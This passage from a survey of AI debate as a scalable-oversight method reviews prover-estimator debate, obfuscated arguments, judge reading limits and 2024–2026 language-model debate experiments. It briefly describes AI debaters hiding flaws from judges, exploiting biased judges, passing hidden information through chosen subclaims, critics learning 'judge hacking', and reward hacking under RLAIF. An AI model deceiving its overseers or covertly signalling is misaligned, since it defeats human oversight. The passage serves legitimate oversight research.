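If all nine pieces of evidence rest on the same laboratory's data, they are right or wrong together, and the vote is right only 67% of the time. The decomposition is still stable because the rule still counts votes, but it gives the wrong answer more often than the designers think, so an honest prover could win with it and still mislead them. The protocol doesn't need stability for safety, but if the designers use votes to obtain stability, the evidence must be independent. The protocol doesn't check this. The judge would have to find out, directly or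 through a further debate, whether the pieces share a source of error, and the researchers leave open how to do that in general.

An argument can't easily be made stable in other ways either. A mathematician can encode almost any problem so that many redundant pieces of evidence bear on each claim, much as a damaged disc still plays because it stores its music with some repetition. But Alice usually couldn't answer the questions this creates, so the argument would fail the first condition instead.

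When the protocol came out, critics objected that it didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because most honest arguments that need many steps are unstable and the protocol gives no guarantee for them. On this view, the physics debates are as hard as before. The objection seems right about chains of reasoning in which every step matters. But the theorem identifies a precise class of arguments that honest debaters can still win, and its proof shows that the protocol needn't reward dishonesty in the other cases.

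Some questions are unstable for reasons other than a long proof. For example, among billions of people, even a slight difference between the heights of men and women in general nearly determines whether the tallest person alive is a man. Changing the estimated chance that a random man is taller than a random woman from 49% to 51% would therefore change the likely answer.

Alice might also know about a flaw and be able to hide it from Bob. In the proof, Bob's estimates draw on Alice's own strategy, so he effectively has access to whatever she knows. Real models should therefore be about equally capable, and Bob should be able to read Alice's reasoning or at least see the same information. The theorem gives no protection if Alice is far more capable than Bob.

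A biased judge is harder to deal with. Suppose people underrate any claim that sounds unpleasant. Alice can word her subclaims to sound unpleasant or harmless, whichever suits her. If Bob estimates the truth, the judge will contradict him at the leaves. If he predicts the judge's biased answers, his estimates for the subclaims will conflict with his estimate for the main claim. Alice can exploit the mismatch in either case. The usual reply is that fully expanding the tree would also give wrong answers if the same people judged every leaf, so debate can at best match the conclusions of careful human judgement. This explains the failure but doesn't fix it, and the researchers list systematic human error as an area where they want better protocols.

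They also mention that a model might use its choice among equally good subclaims to pass on hidden information. This is another drawback of letting the AI choose the decomposition.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2026 result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge needs to read only O(log n) bits concerns a different resource, the number of bits the judge reads from the question and the transcript. Their main theorem shows that debates with so little reading can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the help of an extra text of polynomial length, which can depend on the question's length but not its content.

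In one direction of the proof, Alice writes out the judge's calculation and Bob points to a wrong step in it. In the other direction, the judge reads so few bits that it can reach only polynomially many places in the transcript, whatever those bits are. The debaters can therefore leave out the rounds that no judge would read, which leaves an ordinary debate.

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit can at most double the number of places the judge might look next, so a judge who reads k bits can reach at most about 2ᵏ places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

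Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 bits are enough for a question of that length, whatever the problem's complexity. Their upper bound is higher because it depends on the length of the judge's calculation. If that calculation takes a trillion steps (a million squared), the bound is 43 bits. That is still very little to read, and the exact number hardly affects the argument.

A bit here is one entry in a formal calculation, and the judge checks a single logical operation. Whether a study has a clear methodological flaw is a different kind of question, and a person may need a lot of context to answer it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave debates that include questions about human values as an open problem.

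They also assume all-powerful debaters and don't count the debaters' computation. For a hard problem in PSPACE, the honest side may need exponential time to know what to write or where to point. In Alice's argument about the factors of RSA-2048, the judge would have to read very few bits if Bob knew which range to point to, since he could identify it with a short number. The theorem supports the part of the 2018 case about the judge's effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether a judge could read so little if the debaters had limited computing power.

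## Language models that debate or split up tasks, 2024 to 2026

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate apply to models that already play the game well. Since 2024, researchers have run debates between language models to see how they behave. How much these experiments show about decomposition depends on whether the task was too large to judge whole, who split it, and whether the judge read the full exchange or one disputed claim. In nearly all of them, nobody split the task and the judge read the full exchange. Those experiments test whether a critic or an opponent helps a weak judge, which is only part of the 2018 argument for debate.

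### Judges who couldn't see the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Two models with access to the text argued for answers the researchers had assigned them, and a judge without access picked one. The judge's difficulty came from missing information, as in Ought's experiment with film reviews. A debater who found the right passage could quote it, and nobody had to split the question into smaller ones.

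Kenton and colleagues tested debate in the same year, also without reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves. An earlier attempt to train debaters produced no significant gain.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) builds on five earlier experiments, all of which tested debate and measured how accurate it made the judge. Developers who train by debate also need to know whether the opening answer improves, because users will see that answer without the debate.

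### A critic who points to the mistake

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (June 2026) paired strong models with weaker judges in *When does debate help a weak judge?* One model writes a solution to a programming, logic or mathematics problem. A critic says whether it agrees and why, and the two exchange rebuttals. The judge reads all of this and decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, they also ran "consultancy", in which the model that wrote the solution defends it to the judge without a critic.

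| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Gain in accuracy over consultancy | Change from adding rebuttals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | +1.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | +1.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | +1.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | −5.0 |
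| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | −1.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 | +1.8 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −1.3 |

The gains are in percentage points. The last column gives the change in a score out of 100 that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The three smallest gains could be chance, so debate helped in five of the eight pairings.

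Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as a test case that broke a program or an inconsistency in a grid puzzle. Bob does the same when he names one better holiday destination, and neither he nor the critic needs a decomposition tree. Rebuttals, the closest this experiment came to pursuing a disputed point, added little.

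Elasky and colleagues suspect the judges often just copied the critic. With the two larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap probably reflects question difficulty, since a good critic is more likely to be wrong on harder questions. But if the judge mostly adopts the critic's view, it does little checking of its own, and the result depends on the critic being capable and honest.

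A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, because the critic could agree. Elasky accepted the description. He and his colleagues had let the critic choose its side because they thought this made the comparison with consultancy fairest. They planned to train models under both cooperative and adversarial rules.

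### Training a model that expects criticism

A July 2026 post by Wells and Velja, *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, describes one of the few experiments that tested whether training debaters improved their answers. A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem and a critic attacks the solution. In the shorter version, the judge then decides. In the longer one, the proposer replies and the critic responds again before the judge decides. The proposer chooses which answer to defend, whereas Khan and colleagues assigned each debater a side.

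Both debaters started as Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems. Wells and Velja estimated the cost at about $2.50 a step, or $250 for a 100-step run. They compared the two debate formats with consultancy, which they expected to do worst, and with training directly on whether the answer was correct, which they expected to do best.

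The proposer's accuracy on problems held out of training rose in all four runs. With the weak judge, both debate formats fell between consultancy and direct training, as Wells and Velja had predicted. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart, because that judge could recognise nearly every correct solution from the start. The critic also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, though the proposer's answers kept improving.

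Wells and Velja ran each setting with only one random seed. They also put more effort into the prompts for debate than for consultancy, and they did not try keeping the critic fixed during training. They call the results an illustration and make no claim about which method is better.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* supports the same general conclusion, again on mathematics. When researchers trained a single model on a judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

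None of these runs needed a decomposition. Debaters could split a proof or calculation into steps and pursue them, but the judge saw the whole solution. Wells and Velja came to think that developers may use their most capable models as judges, after tuning them to match people's verdicts. Developers would then be confident only about tasks where people can judge the leaves of the decomposition tree, so they would still need a good tree even with a more capable judge.

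### A critic with and without a reward

Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that debate's advantage over ordinary amplification is that the questioner has a reason to find errors. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) tests part of that idea by comparing a critic that only follows a prompt with one selected for beating the proposer.

For each of 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every exchange. Instead of training models, the researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer kept the best of several solutions, or the critic kept the most damaging of several critiques. Choosing from more candidates stands in for more training.

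On the programming questions, keeping the solutions the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate. Adding a prompted critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's most damaging critique out of ten barely changed accuracy further. Rebuttals helped on the programming questions and grid puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs, where extra thinking time for the proposer worked better than debate.

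This is mild evidence against the 2018 argument, since the critic's incentive to win had no measurable benefit. But Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the question settled. The estimates get noisier as the critic becomes more selective, so the method would miss a small benefit. The questions may also have been easy enough that any competent critic could find what was wrong. The reward should matter most when the flaw is hard to find, and the researchers suggest looking for tasks where a prompted critic fails.

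They name recursive debate as a next step, but extending their method to it would be expensive. One question takes about 52,500 calls to the debaters and costs roughly $500. Two more rounds with 20 replies each would take about 20 million calls.

### One experiment with a tree

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used a tree of claims in a version of prover-estimator debate, run with small language models on QuALITY. Each debate starts from a claim that a given answer is correct. The prover splits claims and pursues them, while the estimator, which can see the text, assigns probabilities. When a claim is simple enough, a stronger model judges it several times and the majority vote decides.

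The prover chose how to split the claim into subclaims, and the verdict depended on a single subclaim that was not split further. The researchers rewarded the estimator for giving probabilities close to the judge's verdicts. They rewarded the prover for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. In one sample debate, from a model with 3 billion parameters, the estimator's probabilities were close to 50% at every level even though it could read the text. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better than the 1-billion-parameter model Guan and Hou began with. The largest took four days to complete 120 training iterations.

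Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and call them "structural rather than artifacts of scale". But the limitations they list include small models and shallow trees, which suggests that scale may have contributed. They also updated the prover only once every five iterations, or at most 20 times in 100 iterations. They describe two other baselines, a single model that answers directly and a debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but give results only for untrained models. The experiment therefore can't show whether prover-estimator debate works with capable models.

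It is more informative about decomposition. If the subclaims don't bear on the original claim, the judge can assess the leaf correctly and learn nothing about the answer. In the theory, a fixed rule guarantees that connection, but here the prover had to make it in ordinary language. A model this weak would probably do no better as the questioner in amplification, since its subquestions would stray from the original question in the same way.

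### Too weak to find a hidden flaw

These experiments don't show whether language models would produce obfuscated arguments, as people did in the physics debates. Commenters on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post that announced the protocol, discuss why earlier work hadn't settled this either.

Irving wrote that the experiments since 2020 on debate and other ways of supervising models had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought this had also discouraged people from studying the details. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

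Barnes agreed and suggested a different standard. Many studies test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which takes so many examples that each one has to be quick and shallow. She preferred to have well-informed, trained judges engage deeply with each question, and then check whether they got the right answer with very high reliability.

A rough calculation illustrates her point. To detect an improvement from 60% to 65% accuracy, an experimenter needs about 1,500 questions in each group by the usual standards. But if a protocol fails in one debate out of ten, 30 debates will reveal at least one failure about 96% of the time. An experimenter with a small budget can afford 30 deep debates but not 3,000, and debates must be deep for obfuscated arguments to go unnoticed. Irving replied that this high standard had set Barnes's physics experiments apart from some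 of the work that followed.

They disagreed more about what the new protocol had achieved than about experiments. Barnes also acknowledged that the problem of obfuscated arguments might be rare. Her method for building them might not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with arguments based on several independent lines of evidence. Experiments could check both possibilities.

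Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a dataset for the second possibility. The question would be whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so checking the steps wouldn't settle the question, and the debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wanted to know how often an honest debater can find a stable argument for such questions, and he wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like.

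None of the 2026 experiments above used a dataset built to provoke obfuscation. Guan and Hou say they did not construct examples with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and they leave deep trees with hidden flaws to the last stage of their planned future work. The other experiments used problems with known answers, where a critic can often point to a specific mistake. Strong results on such problems would not show that obfuscation is rare elsewhere.

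### Judging one subclaim

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have argued that recursion is worth the trouble because it makes better use of people's time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Part of the argument assumes that people give good answers when they act as judges. A commenter on the online version asked why, in that case, developers need anything more complicated than direct human supervision.

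The reply, posted as Marie_DB and evidently by Buhl, gives two reasons. First, people can evaluate flaws they would never have found themselves, so a capable critic helps them give better answers. Second, people in recursive debate judge only one subclaim, which the debaters choose as the one most likely to decide the contest. This takes less time than reading the whole debate, and a smaller question is probably easier to answer. In another comment, Buhl added that recursion may favour honesty, because a debater can lose on one inconsistency and can't hide it among many other claims.

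A debate that ends at a short leaf almost certainly saves time. The claim that a leaf is easier to judge, which the reply qualifies with "probably", is less certain. In Ought's experiment, people often misjudged a single step even when it was short. The language-model experiments provide almost no evidence, because the judge ruled on a leaf only in Guan and Hou's, where the leaves often had little connection to the question.

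Buhl's comparison is with direct supervision, though, and not with amplification. A person in amplification doesn't read the whole tree either.

Another commenter doubted that training would produce good enough debaters. The tree can be exponentially large, so debaters must play very well in parts of it that training has hardly explored. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers would have no clear sign that they had trained enough.

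The alternative is to have the debaters write out their whole case, as people do in competitive debating. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former high-school debater, recommends borrowing rules from American policy debate, which bars new arguments in closing speeches and lets the side defending the proposition speak last. These rules would stop a critic from saving its best objection for the final turn, which was a problem in Wells and Velja's experiment.

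Elasky, who also used to debate competitively, replied that human debates offer limited guidance. Making both sides present their full case at the start brings back the length limit that Barnes noted in 2020 about the same remedy. He added that a rule against late arguments could still help in free-form debates. For tree-shaped debates, he suggested the existing remedy of letting a debater accept a penalty in exchange for another round to answer a bad objection.

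### No test of the two schemes side by side

None of these experiments trains a model by amplification or compares amplification with debate on the same tasks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* was motivated by the lack of a common way to compare the many proposed methods of supervising capable models. The evidence on amplification with trained models consists mainly of the five puzzles from 2018, where a program supplied every split, and Ought's attempt to get GPT-2 to imitate people's splits.

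Comparing debate with amplification would require questions that are too large for the judge to take in whole but have known answers, so that researchers can score both schemes. It would also require varying who asks the subquestions separately from whether that questioner is rewarded for exposing mistakes, since the schemes differ in both. Arcadia Alignment varied the reward and kept the model the same, but its critic never split a question. Guan and Hou let a model split questions, but the model was too weak to learn anything from the reward.
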